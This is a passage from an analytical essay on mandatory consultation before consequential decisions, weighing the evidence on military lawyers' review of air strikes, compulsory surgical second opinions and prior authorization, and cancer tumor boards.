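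Lawyers first reviewed air targets systematically in the 1991 Gulf War, working from Central Command's headquarters in Florida and from bunkers in Riyadh. Their position still depended on personalities, and a prominent Air Force planner had one removed from his targeting cell after a clash. By the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, they worked around the clock in the air operations center at Al Udeid in Qatar. The base later moved their sleeping quarters closer to the operations floor so they could arrive within minutes. In Israel, a former military lawyer told Jones that a lawyer in a planning meeting was unheard of in the 1990s, and the army created its wartime legal team in 2007, the year after its war in Lebanon.

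### What the evidence can show

Jones interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other military personnel with experience of targeting, mostly American and Israeli. One adviser estimated that he had advised on well over 1,000 operations in Afghanistan alone. Lawyers reported that commanders often just asked whether they could go ahead, as if lawyers could grant permission. One lawyer thought his advice had "almost divine power" to make a commander hesitate.

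The interviews are the best evidence that advice changes decisions, but they mostly record lawyers' views of their own influence. Nobody has published a count of how many strikes lawyers opposed and how many of those went ahead. Jones documents at least one that did. A lawyer in Afghanistan told a commander that nobody had positively identified the vehicles in a convoy as hostile and that children were present. The commander attacked anyway, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians.

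Dickinson's *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* also relied on interviews with American military lawyers. She found that lawyers in the field had largely absorbed the values of international law and could help produce lawful decisions, especially where the force's organization supported them. This fits Jones's account and has the same weakness, since the lawyers were describing the effect of their own advice.

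The most often cited evidence on outcomes is a comparison by Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organization, which found that time-sensitive strikes tend to kill more civilians than planned ones. According to Jones's summary, strikes in support of troops already in combat were the most dangerous. Planned strikes get more legal review, but they also get better intelligence, a formal estimate of civilian harm and a wider choice of weapons, and the people who order them are not under fire. The comparison therefore shows that the whole deliberate process is associated with fewer civilian deaths, but it cannot show how much of the difference is due to the lawyer. To measure that, researchers would need to compare similar time-sensitive strikes with and without a lawyer present, and the forces that hold such records do not publish them.

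The attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, suggests how much checks before a strike depend on information and time. On October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on a trauma center run by Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, and killed 42 people. The American military's investigation found that the crew had mistaken it for a nearby building that the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. About a minute before firing, they sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's. The military later disciplined 16 people.

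A stronger veto would not have saved the hospital, because nobody at headquarters saw anything to object to. The crew had in effect consulted people who had the decisive fact, but gave them only a minute to find it. An automatic check of the coordinates against the list would probably have helped more than another legal opinion. Better intelligence might also have prevented the American drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021, which killed 10 civilians and which the Pentagon later called a tragic mistake.

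Experiments have come closer to testing the quality of legal judgment than the effect of advice. *Unreliable Protection* (2020) examined how consistently people apply the rule of proportionality. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that the researchers gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 American citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts and officers, unlike the citizens, responded well to the relevant facts, but the experts disagreed about how much harm was acceptable. If that holds among military lawyers, whether a strike receives a legal objection may depend partly on who is on duty. A commander planning weeks ahead could ask several lawyers and look for disagreement, but one with a fleeting target has to rely on whoever is there.

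None of these experiments measured whether commanders chose differently when a lawyer advised them. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) tested the judgments of 331 lawyers and legal academics on targeted killing, not the decisions of anyone they advised. Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, asked 3,000 ordinary Americans to weigh legal, moral and military considerations. Research published by the ICRC found that training in the law of war, especially intensive training, made combatants' attitudes more restrained. That finding is much more relevant to whether soldiers should be taught the law than to whether their commanders should have to consult a lawyer.

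### Restraint and licence

Legal advice can make an attack more likely as well as less likely. After the Vietnam War, American legal advisers told commanders that they could lawfully do some things they had assumed were illegal. Some promoters of this work called the law a "force multiplier", the military term for something that makes a force more effective.

Israel's policy of killing suspected militants outside battle is a starker example. On December 31, 2000, army snipers shot Thabet Thabet, a Palestinian dentist and politician, in his home town in the West Bank. The Israeli government later said he was a leader of an armed militia. The Intercept (2018) reports that the killing raised the question of how it could be legal, and that the army's chief of staff called the International Law Department. Its lawyers worked out a justification that the army could use again, based on the laws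 of war, under which an army may attack members of enemy armed forces even when they are not fighting.

Jones concludes that lawyers both constrain violence and enable it. They can do both in good faith, since an accurate adviser will correct commanders who think the law is looser than it is as well as those who think it is stricter. Whether advice saves civilians on balance then depends on which mistake commanders make more often, and nobody has measured that. Merriam and his colleague learned that senior Israeli commanders also held back for reasons other than the law, often turning down clearly lawful strikes because of the likely publicity or other policy concerns.

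Consultation could also license harm more subtly. A commander who hears "no legal objection" may take it to mean that the strike is right, and stop asking whether it is necessary. Jones (2021) warns in *Almost divine power* that the law is not always a helpful guide to right and wrong in decisions to kill. One senior American adviser told Jones that he felt more like a chaplain than a lawyer, because commanders came to him for absolution. The risk is plausible, and it would apply to any consultee with a narrow remit and great authority. However, the interviews show only that some commanders seek reassurance, and don't establish that they order more strikes once they have it.

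A record of the final approval shows only that a lawyer agreed. If each file also showed what the commander proposed before hearing from the lawyer, what the lawyer advised and what then happened, researchers could count how often advice stopped an attack, changed it or made it possible, which would help to settle the argument.

### Changes since 2025

Since 2025, the American government has changed who gives this advice and how many people can give it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force that year, claiming that they would be "roadblocks to orders" from the president, according to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*. In 2026, soon after the United States went to war with Iran, he ordered a review of all military legal offices, arguing that they had become bloated and kept lawyers from advising commanders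 in the field. The Czech news site natoaktual.cz, citing Military.com, reports that the review covers rules of engagement and the law of operations, and will consider giving some uniformed lawyers' work to civilians.

The departures continued in July 2026, when Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that he would retire nearly a year early, citing family reasons. Rutledge reports in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* that current and former officers still found the move worrying as part of a wider pattern of senior people leaving with little explanation.

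Meanwhile, the Pentagon has authorized up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges, according to *JAGs Shouldn't Be Civilian Prosecutors*, a Bulwark opinion article opposing the policy, and others have become temporary federal prosecutors. By June 2026 the administration had moved dozens into such jobs. That month, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Republicans in Congress had removed a proposed limit on the practice. These transfers are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's aim of putting more lawyers beside commanders in the field.

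The Pentagon also cut work on the information lawyers depend on. In 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm. Huntley thought making harm reduction an explicit aim of every operation would do more than any other step. In March 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the office that coordinated the work. Lawyers can still ask how many civilians are in a building, but they will probably get worse answers if fewer people collect that information.

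The clearest reported case of dissent concerns American attacks, beginning in September 2025, on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the government says were carrying drugs. The attacks also raised the question of whether Congress had to approve them. In November 2025, NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees operations in the region, had concluded before the first attack that the strikes would be unlawful, and that more senior officials had overruled him. The commander, Admiral Alvin Holsey, retired late that year with two years left in his term.

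If the report is right, the government consulted the lawyer in time, received a clear objection and went ahead with the strike. Article 82 would not have prevented this even if the United States had joined the treaty, and American practice did not require anyone to publish reasons for rejecting the advice. The objection became public only because people told reporters about it.

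## Compulsory second opinions before surgery

An insurer with a compulsory second-opinion program pays in full for certain operations only if the patient first sees a second doctor. The patient is the decider and the second doctor is the consultee. The evidence here is better than for military lawyers' advice on air strikes, though not as good as the programs' supporters claimed. Insurers can see which operations a second doctor opposed and which ones they later paid for, while nobody has published a count of the air strikes that military lawyers opposed.

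The first program began in New York in 1972, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *State Evaluation of Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs*. Cornell University's medical center set it up with a benefit fund run jointly by a union and employers. Eugene McCarthy, the doctor in charge, reported in 1974 that second doctors had not confirmed 18.7 percent of the proposed operations and that the program had saved $2.63 for every dollar it cost.

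His figures interested Congress, which wanted to contain the cost of Medicare (federal insurance for older people) and Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes). A House subcommittee concluded that American surgeons had performed about 2 million unnecessary operations in 1974. Massachusetts and Michigan set up compulsory second-opinion programs for Medicaid patients in 1976. In *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985), the record of a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging, McCarthy estimated that 15 to 20 million Americans had a compulsory program in their health benefits by then.

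The committee's staff attributed much of the surgery to local habit. Surgeons performed hysterectomies 80 percent more often in the South than in the Northeast, and the likelihood of hernia repair varied by as much as 380 percent between regions of Massachusetts. Differences this large suggest that many surgeons were misjudging when to operate, but they do not show whether regions with high rates did too much surgery or regions with low rates did too little.

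### What the rule asked of patients

The programs applied to elective operations, meaning ones that can wait. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicaid Mandatory Second Surgical Opinion Programs* describes the rules in the 14 states whose Medicaid programs required second opinions in 1990. Oregon's rule covered every elective operation on a hospital inpatient. The other 13 states each listed between 2 and 27 operations. All 13 lists included hysterectomy, 12 included tonsil or adenoid removal, and 10 included gallbladder removal. Most states had picked frequent, expensive operations when they started, and few later checked whether those choices still made sense. Some lists had not changed since the early 1980s, and only Colorado reviewed its list every year.

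In McCarthy's programs, the organizers arranged the appointment and the patient chose among board-certified specialists. State rules were less consistent. Seven states kept a panel of approved doctors, and six required board certification or eligibility for it. Eleven restricted business ties between the two doctors. Seven barred the second doctor from performing the operation, which removed a temptation to recommend it, while six let the second doctor operate. Missouri and Tennessee had no restrictions.

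Larry Penberthy, a Seattle engineer and mountain climber, told the Senate committee that a cardiologist had pressed him to have a heart bypass within ten days, and that he then collected several more opinions. Two of the doctors he saw turned out to be working partners, and he said partners tend to share a philosophy and gain from the same recommendations. He also thought that five of his six doctors had missed the extra arteries that years of climbing had developed around his blockages. This is one patient's account, but it illustrates why whoever gives the second opinion should be independent, which rules about business ties alone cannot guarantee.

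If a patient skipped the consultation, ten of the 14 states paid nothing for the operation. Pennsylvania paid the surgeon and the hospital half the usual amount, and Tennessee, Washington and Wisconsin paid the hospital but not the surgeon.

The states were much more lenient with patients who attended and then rejected the advice. Nine of the 14 paid for the operation even if the second doctor did not confirm the need for it. When two doctors disagree, the insurer does not know which is right, and McCarthy thought the patient was the natural person to decide. Some programs called for a third opinion to break the tie. The other five states paid only if the second doctor confirmed the operation. Patients there were still legally free to have it, but people on Medicaid could rarely have paid for it themselves, so the second doctor nearly had a veto.

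### Few patients went unless they had to

Insurers also tried offering second opinions without requiring them. McCarthy found that 1 to 3 percent of eligible surgical patients took up the offer. Fewer than 3 percent of patients took part in Medicare's voluntary trials in New York and Detroit from 1978 to 1981, even though Medicare waived the patient's share of the fee. Medicare's national telephone line for people seeking a second opinion received about 1,000 calls a month, or about 20 per state.

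Fear of offending the first doctor was probably one reason. McCarthy said that at least half of the patients in compulsory programs asked the organizers not to tell their own doctor about the visit, although in his experience no doctor objected when the second one got in touch. When a rule sends everyone for a second opinion, patients don't have to admit to having doubts.

People who volunteer for a second opinion seem to have better reasons for doubt than most. A voluntary plan for car workers in Michigan had a nonconfirmation rate of 30 percent, compared with 14 to 18 percent in McCarthy's compulsory programs. Thomas Graboys, a Harvard heart specialist, described 100 patients, most of whom had come to him on their own initiative after other doctors recommended a bypass. He advised surgery for only 15. Nine of the other 85 had the operation anyway, and one of the remaining 76 had died by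 follow-up, 6 to 38 months later. This is encouraging, but his patients were medically stable and highly motivated, and he had no comparison group of similar patients who all had surgery.

A compulsory rule still catches far more doubtful operations, because it reaches everyone. Among 1,000 patients advised to have surgery, a voluntary plan with 2 percent participation and a 30 percent nonconfirmation rate produces six objections. A compulsory plan with perfect attendance and a 16 percent rate produces 160. The drawback is that the other 840 patients must make an extra trip, only to have the recommendation confirmed. Wallace Law, a patient at the Senate hearing, hesitated to endorse compulsion because it would depend on what medical facilities people had nearby.

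### What the evaluations found

The largest study was McCarthy's own, of the Cornell and New York Hospital program, which over eight years covered 470,000 people in voluntary plans and 273,000 in a compulsory one. When a second opinion did not confirm the need for surgery, his group followed the patient for up to five years to see whether they had the operation. The study's main conclusion was that compulsory programs saved money and voluntary ones did not reach enough people to be worthwhile. About a third of the savings it counted came from gains in productivity, such as less missed work, and the rest from lower medical bills.

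Abt Associates, a research firm, reached a similar view in a 1981 and 1982 study for the agency that ran Medicare, which compared the voluntary Medicare trials with Massachusetts's compulsory Medicaid program. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the study found that the voluntary version could not save money because too few patients took part, while the compulsory one reduced the number of operations by 20 percent and saved about $1 million a year. The Senate committee's staff, citing a draft of the agency's own study, reported that elective surgery rates in Massachusetts fell by as much as 30 percent and that the program saved $4.30 per dollar spent. The draft also found "no appreciable impact on health outcomes" among uncomplicated cases.

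The follow-ups below show how often second doctors objected to surgery and how many of the patients concerned then went without it. The most recent, *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Worner, Chen and colleagues, including McCarthy, 1997), covers members of a service employees' union, Local 32B-J, and their dependents.

| Program | Nonconfirmation rate | Patients who then had no operation | Source |
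|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell's compulsory programs, to 1985 | 14–18% | Two-thirds to almost 80%, over up to five years | Senate Special Committee on Aging |
| Eight state Medicaid programs, about 1990 | 0.59–10.6%, average 4.9% | About half, in three of the states | HHS Office of Inspector General |
| Local 32B-J, 1993–1994 | 9% (490 of 5,601) | 62%, over two years | Worner and colleagues |

The last figures in each row look like a heed rate, the share of a consultee's objections that the decider acts on, but they probably overstate the second opinion's influence. Some patients would have changed their minds anyway, and the fund's claims would not include an operation that the patient paid for through another insurer. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how many patients skip surgery after a second doctor confirms the need for it.

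In the union fund, cancelled operations made up between 5 and 6 percent of all those reviewed (62 percent of 9 percent), and the advice may not have caused every cancellation. Operations in Massachusetts fell by an estimated 20 percent. If that estimate is right, most of the fall probably came from operations that surgeons stopped proposing once they expected a review, a response called the sentinel effect.

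Oregon, Colorado and Minnesota refused to pay for surgery after a nonconfirmation, and they had the lowest nonconfirmation rates among the Medicaid programs. The five states with the highest rates all paid regardless. Second doctors may hesitate to object when the patient would lose coverage as a result, or surgeons may propose fewer doubtful operations where a nonconfirmation is binding. Eight states are too few to show which explanation is right, and Oregon also reviewed every kind of inpatient operation, including many that nobody would dispute. If second doctors do hesitate, giving a consultee more power could produce fewer objections.

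The financial return seems to have shrunk over time. Worner and colleagues estimated a benefit-cost ratio of 1.34, about half the ratio McCarthy reported in the 1970s. Wisconsin's Medicaid second-opinion program saved money in its 1981 evaluation and broke even in 1985. A later evaluation had covered two kinds of operation by 1991, and second opinions saved enough to cover their cost for only one.

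### Why the programs' value stayed uncertain

In 1986, Congress asked for a report on such programs, including whether they kept patients from care they needed. Barton and Newhouse (1989) reviewed the literature for that report at RAND, a research institute, in *Second Surgical Opinion Programs*. In a later journal version, Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) concluded that the value of the programs "remains an open question". Every study they read had at least one of three flaws: it lacked a proper control group, it counted costs or results too narrowly (for example, by leaving out what patients spent on other treatment), or it was too short or too small to detect changes in how a general population used medical care.

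The missing control group is the most damaging of these faults. Surgery rates change for many reasons, including new drugs, new payment rules and fashion among surgeons, so a fall after an insurer introduces a program does not show that the program caused it. At the 1985 hearing, a Medicare official said that existing reviews of hospital admissions were enough. Senator John Heinz replied that only a controlled experiment could show whether second opinions added anything, and the official conceded that the agency was not planning one. The agency's research office had earlier supported a compulsory program that included an evaluation of costs and health from the start.

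Lindsey and Newhouse also considered what happens when the second doctor is wrong. If 100 of every 1,000 proposed operations are unnecessary, and second doctors object to 80 percent of those and mistakenly to 5 percent of the necessary ones, they will object to 80 unnecessary operations and 45 necessary ones. More than a third of their objections will be wrong. If surgeons become more careful and only 30 operations in 1,000 are unnecessary, the same second doctors will object to 24 unnecessary operations and about 48 necessary ones. Two-thirds of their objections will then be wrong, and patients who follow them will lose more often than they gain. A nonconfirmation rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a program catches bad proposals or mainly obstructs good ones.

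This may be close to what happened in Michigan, which ended its program in 1990. State officials said that half of the patients whose second opinion did not support surgery had it anyway, and that a separate review of hospital admissions found only about 3 percent of operations medically unnecessary. They also thought that surgeons had become used to having their decisions checked. Private insurers similarly said that second doctors now usually confirmed the first recommendation, so the early savings were no longer possible.

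The Inspector General's office also changed its position. In 1983 it had urged compulsory programs for both Medicare and Medicaid, estimating that they would save $157 million a year. After surveying the states in 1990, it found that only three had recently evaluated their programs and that the data did not justify a national rule. A program can stop saving money because it has already changed what surgeons do, and ending it might let the old habits return, but none of the evaluations could test for this.

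### A randomized trial in maternity wards

The controlled experiment that Heinz wanted eventually took place in Latin America, on a different operation. *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) matched 34 hospitals in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to adopt a new policy. Doctors at these hospitals had to get a colleague's opinion before performing a non-emergency caesarean, and written clinical guidelines set out when the operation was justified. The researchers randomized whole hospitals because such a rule changes how an entire ward behaves. Their comparison therefore also captured caesareans that doctors never proposed because they expected to have to defend them.

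*Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section*, a later systematic review, reports that the caesarean rate fell by 1.9 percentage points relative to the matched hospitals, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.8. The true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Unplanned caesareans fell by 2.2 points, while planned ones did not change. Althabe and colleagues calculated that the policy would prevent 22 caesareans during labor for every 1,000 deliveries, without affecting the health of mothers or babies or the mothers' satisfaction.

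The trial did not test why the effect was small, but its design suggests some reasons. A doctor and patient often decide on a planned caesarean well before the birth and prepare for it, so a colleague consulted later is commenting on a decision that has already been made. The second doctor also worked in the same hospital as the first and had much the same training and habits. The American programs sent the advice to the patient, who had to undergo the operation and had time to reconsider, while the Latin American policy sent it to the doctor, who had already reached a conclusion. Finally, agreeing is probably safer for the colleague, who may share the blame if they argue against a caesarean and the baby is then harmed.

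The modest result is still the best evidence that compulsory second opinions can reduce surgery. The hospitals introduced the second opinions and the guidelines together, so their effects can't be separated. The result is also weak evidence about elective surgery in general, since there is much less time for consultation during labor than before a hernia repair.

Doctors disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the trouble. *Preventing unnecessary caesarean sections*, a commentary by Porter and Bhattacharya (2004) in the same issue of the Lancet, called it "marginal". Contemporary OB/GYN's *Second opinions reduce CS rate slightly* reports that 87 percent of those asked thought the policy feasible in public hospitals, but only 41 percent thought it feasible in private ones. The policy requires a second doctor to be available at any hour, and a small hospital may not have one. SUPPORT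 Summaries (2016), a digest of research for health officials, suggests that a compulsory second opinion may reduce repeat caesareans when doctors also present their cases to colleagues afterwards, but that this combination may have little or no effect on the overall caesarean rate.

### Approval instead of advice

Insurers mostly replaced the compulsory second opinion with prior authorization, which requires the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. By 1990, the District of Columbia and 34 of the states without a compulsory second-opinion program used some form of advance review for Medicaid. Michigan's officials preferred advance review partly because the state could keep the medical criteria up to date itself instead of relying on each second doctor to know the latest treatments.

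Compulsory second opinions and prior authorization have similar triggers, usually a list of expensive or doubtful treatments. A second doctor sees the patient and advises them, while a reviewer for prior authorization usually sees only the records and answers to whoever is paying. In most of the second-opinion programs, a patient could hear an objection and still have the operation at the insurer's expense. An insurer that refuses authorization will not pay, so for most patients the refusal works as a veto, even though they are legally free to buy the treatment themselves.

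Second opinions survived mainly as something patients are entitled to ask for. *Who gets second opinions?* (1999) found that six states required health plans to provide or authorize them, and that 19 percent of people who had seen a doctor in the previous year had obtained one. AHRQ PSNet, a federal patient-safety site, describes a large national program in which second opinions changed the diagnosis or treatment for more than 40 percent of the patients who requested them. Only 61 percent planned to follow the advice, and it is unknown how often the advice was correct.

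A few insurers still send patients for second opinions. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a review, describes one such service. After it began, the rate of spinal surgery fell 29 percent and monthly spine-related costs per member fell 12 percent. Use of physiatrists, who treat pain and disability without operating, rose 69 percent, which suggests that patients were seeing a different kind of specialist, not just another surgeon. However, the study of this service compared costs before and after the change, the design Lindsey and Newhouse had criticized. A study of another insurer's service found that presurgical costs rose 83 percent.

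Medicare largely avoided prior authorization outside its privately run plans until January 1, 2026, when it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year test in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions of prior authorization in the history of traditional Medicare. Technology companies use artificial intelligence and other tools to review requests for selected services. According to *CMMI Releases New Prior Authorization Model for Medicare*, a notice from the Association of American Medical Colleges, doctors and other providers can choose whether to submit a request. DLA Piper's *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026) explains that those who don't submit one face a medical review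 before Medicare pays.

WISeR also gives its reviewers a financial stake in their decisions, which the old programs tried to avoid. Many states barred second doctors from performing the operation so that they would not profit from recommending it. Under WISeR, the companies' pay depends on how much they save the government by stopping payment for unnecessary or uncovered services, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS to add prior authorization for traditional Medicare services*. The reviewers therefore have a financial reason to object, while a surgeon may have one to operate. These biases could offset each other in some cases, but the patient has much less say in the result than in the old programs, where patients heard both doctors and made the choice.

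## Tumor boards before cancer treatment

A tumor board gives a cancer doctor the views of several specialties at once, whereas a second-opinion program supplied the view of one more doctor. According to *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment*, a tumor board's core members are a surgeon, a medical oncologist (who treats cancer with drugs), a radiation oncologist, an interventional radiologist and a pathologist. Nurses, geneticists, psychologists and others may join them. In the meetings described in *Practice and Impact of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards on Patient Management*, someone presents the patient's laboratory results, scans and pathology findings, and the group debates them and makes a recommendation.

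Meetings are usually weekly, and the time for each patient can be short. *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* (Walraven, van der Hel and colleagues, 2022), a literature review, reports that observers of 30 Dutch meetings on colorectal cancer saw 741 cases, about 25 per meeting. A two-hour meeting would allow about five minutes per case. Boards elsewhere discussed closer to ten patients per meeting.

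The recommendation is normally advisory. The treating doctor is often a member of the board, so the decider may be sitting among the consultees.

### Where review is compulsory

Walraven and colleagues report that national guidelines in the Netherlands, Britain, France, the United States and Australia require a board to discuss nearly all cancer patients before their first treatment, though strong evidence that this improves survival or quality of life is lacking. The basis for the requirement differs by country. France put it in its 2003 national cancer plan and later made it a condition of a hospital's license to treat cancer. England introduced it through health service policy. A 1995 report set out principles for organizing this kind of care, and 1996 guidance recommended sending every breast cancer patient to a team that handled at least 100 new cases a year.

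In the United States, the Commission on Cancer, a program of the American College of Surgeons, expects the hospitals it accredits to have tumor boards, according to Oncology Nursing News' *Tumor Boards* (2013). A hospital without one risks losing its accreditation, but a doctor who treats a patient without consulting a board does not break the law.

Some boards have more power, such as molecular tumor boards, which interpret the genetic profile of a patient's tumor and look for a drug to match. Russo, Giacobini and colleagues (2026) report in *Molecular Tumor Boards clinical impact on patient care and structural features* that these boards take part in German decisions about paying for off-label drugs (drugs used for a purpose the regulator has not approved). In France, patients often need a board's recommendation to get such drugs, which gives the board something close to a veto.

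### The Veterans Affairs study

*Tumor Boards and the Quality of Cancer Care* (Keating, Landrum and colleagues, 2013), the best-known test of ordinary boards, found almost no link between having a board and patients' care or survival. The researchers surveyed all 138 medical centers of the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats military veterans. Thirty-five had no tumor board, 62 had one general board, and 41 had more than one. The researchers then compared patients diagnosed with cancer between 2001 and 2004 on 27 measures of treatment quality, use of services and survival.

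Seaman (2012) reports in *Tumor boards may add little to VA cancer care* that seven of the 27 measures differed between centers with and without a tumor board, and not always in the board's favor. For example, 75 percent of patients with one type of lymphoma received the recommended drug rituximab at centers with a general board, compared with 89 percent at centers with none.

Testing 27 measures at the usual 5 percent threshold should produce one or two "significant" results by luck alone. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here to about 0.2 percent. Only one difference between centers with and without a tumor board remained significant after this correction. About 62 percent of patients with small cell lung cancer still confined to one side of the chest received both chemotherapy and radiation at centers with a board, against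 28 percent at centers without one. Yet one-year survival for small cell lung cancer as a whole was nearly the same everywhere, at 25 to 27 percent, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Shows Little Association of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards with Measures of Care*. Three-year survival from colon cancer was 57.5 percent at centers with no board, 58.2 percent with a general board and 60.2 percent with a specialized one, differences that chance could explain.

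The correction is strict and can hide real effects. Seven differences out of 27 is also more than chance would usually produce, so the centers probably did differ in some ways, but the differences did not consistently favor centers with a board.

The study's weakness is that it recorded only whether a center had a tumor board, not which patients the board discussed, who attended or whether anyone followed its advice. Doctors at centers without a board may also have consulted one another informally. Keating and colleagues suggested that either the boards did not improve care or boards vary so much that knowing that a center has one reveals little.

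### Studies that found longer survival

Studies usually find that patients whose cases go before a tumor board live longer than those whose cases don't. In *Association of Provider Specialty and Multidisciplinary Care With Hepatocellular Carcinoma Treatment*, Serper, Taddei and colleagues (2017) followed 3,988 veterans with the most common form of liver cancer. Tumor boards had reviewed 34 percent of them. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the reviewed patients had a 17 percent lower risk of death at any given time (a hazard ratio of 0.83). The Hospitalist had reported a reduction of about 13 percent, based on an earlier version presented at a conference.

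Review by a board had no clear link with receiving active treatment, although boards should help mainly by getting patients better treatment. The 17 percent advantage also remained after the researchers accounted for the treatments each patient received. Boards may have improved care in ways the data didn't record, such as avoiding a risky procedure. The advantage could also have arisen because boards discussed healthier patients. In the same model, patients who saw a palliative care specialist early had twice the risk of death, presumably because doctors sent dying patients to these specialists.

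Timing alone can produce a false benefit. Imagine 100 patients, 20 of whom die before the board can discuss their cases. The board discusses 60 of the remaining 80. Half of those 60 die within a year, as do half of the other 20, so the discussion makes no difference. Yet the death rate is 50 percent among the 60 discussed patients and 75 percent among the 40 undiscussed ones, because the undiscussed deaths include the first 20 as well as the later 10. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* names this error, which arises because patients must live long enough to enter the treated group. It matters a great deal in a disease like liver cancer, where a quarter of the veterans died within about five months.

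Selection adds to the problem, because the patients whom boards discuss tend to be healthier to begin with. Stirling, Tissera and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Multidisciplinary Lung Cancer Meeting Presentation in a Clinical Quality Registry*, examined 18,597 lung cancer patients in the Australian state of Victoria, two-thirds of whom had been discussed by a board. Sixty-two percent of the discussed patients were fully active or nearly so, compared with 34 percent of the others. The discussed patients were also less likely to have cancer that had spread to distant organs. When the researchers matched patients on fitness, stage and other characteristics, the discussed patients with non-small cell lung cancer, the main type, still had a 12 percent lower risk of death. However, matching can account only for what hospitals record, and they had recorded no fitness score for about half of the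 undiscussed patients.

Matching patients also shrank the benefit in a Korean study of liver cancer, *Multidisciplinary approach is associated with improved survival of hepatocellular carcinoma patients*. Across all 6,619 patients, care by a multidisciplinary team was associated with a 53 percent lower risk of death. Among 1,396 closely matched patients, the risk was 33 percent lower. Better matching might have reduced the difference further.

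A 2025 study followed 242 patients at one hospital in Taiwan who had stage III lung cancer, which has usually reached nearby lymph nodes. According to ReachMD's *Impacts of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards and Surgery Integration on NSCLC Survival*, median survival was 30.9 months for patients whom a board had discussed and 14.9 months for the rest. After adjustment for other factors, the boards' effect on survival was not statistically significant (hazard ratio 0.74, P = 0.092), although ReachMD's opening describes it as independent. Surgery was a much stronger predictor of survival. Boards might have led more patients to surgery, or doctors might have been more likely to bring operable patients to the board.

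Combining many such studies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove a bias they share. *Different treatment modalities for advanced laryngeal cancer* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 59 studies and 134,287 patients that found longer survival with these meetings. Molecular boards have also been tested in randomized trials, which Russo and colleagues analyzed separately from the retrospective studies. Treatment guided by a board was associated with a 38 percent lower risk of death in the retrospective studies and a 13 percent lower risk in the trials, where the confidence interval just included no effect. The trials and the other studies covered different patients and drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. The trials showed a clearer benefit in delaying the cancer's growth. Because they tested a board together with the drugs it chose, they are weaker evidence about boards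 that choose among standard treatments.

### The Glasgow reform

A study of breast cancer care in Glasgow avoids most of these problems by comparing all patients in one area with all patients in the surrounding areas, whether or not a team had discussed them. In October 1995 the Greater Glasgow health board set up multidisciplinary teams in its hospitals, while neighboring boards in the west of Scotland did not. *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival* (Kesson, Allardice and colleagues, 2012) traced 13,722 women from both areas.

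Breast cancer mortality was 11 percent higher in Glasgow than in the neighboring areas before the reform and 18 percent lower afterwards. Five-year survival rose from 71.3 to 79.2 percent in Glasgow and from 73.6 to 75.9 percent in the neighboring areas, so Glasgow gained about 5.6 points more.

The weekly meeting was only one part of the change. A specialist surgeon who did more than 50 breast cancer operations a year led each team. The teams worked to written guidelines, audited their results and reviewed them regularly with the director of public health. Doctors outside the five main centers who operated on only a few patients had to stop treating breast cancer. Kesson and colleagues doubt that specialist surgery alone explains the gain, since specialists had already been treating some of the patients. But the benefit they found was about as large as the one earlier research had attributed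 to specialist surgeons. The study is good evidence that the changes together saved lives, but it cannot show how much the meetings contributed.

Women over 80 gained the most. Kesson and colleagues suggest that guidelines with no age limit may have given doctors the confidence to treat older patients actively.

### What makes a board work

Walraven and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that meetings go better when the members prepare, all the core specialists attend, a qualified person chairs and an administrator provides support. The treating doctor's presence is especially useful. They did not examine survival, and they sometimes had to assume what makes a good meeting, for example that an incomplete team is a risk. There is less evidence about real teams. In *Breast cancer teams* (2003), Haward, Amir and colleagues studied 72 English teams and found that those with more patients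 and a larger share of specialist nurses performed better.

Frequent attendance may also matter. The ASCO Post's *Oncologist Participation in Tumor Board Meetings May Be Associated With Improved Outcomes* describes a survey of about 1,600 American doctors. Patients with two kinds of advanced cancer lived longer if their doctors attended a board at least weekly. Patients of weekly attenders also had 60 percent higher odds of joining a clinical trial. The lead researcher, Kenneth Kehl, cautioned in ecancer's *Oncologist participation in tumour board meetings may be associated with improved outcomes* that the study found few links between participation and survival overall.

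Even well-attended tumor boards in different cities can give different advice on the same case. Danish lung cancer teams disagreed about 16 of 60 invented cases, according to *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced*. The disagreements concerned the stage of the disease and whether to aim for a cure.

### Advice that nobody carries out

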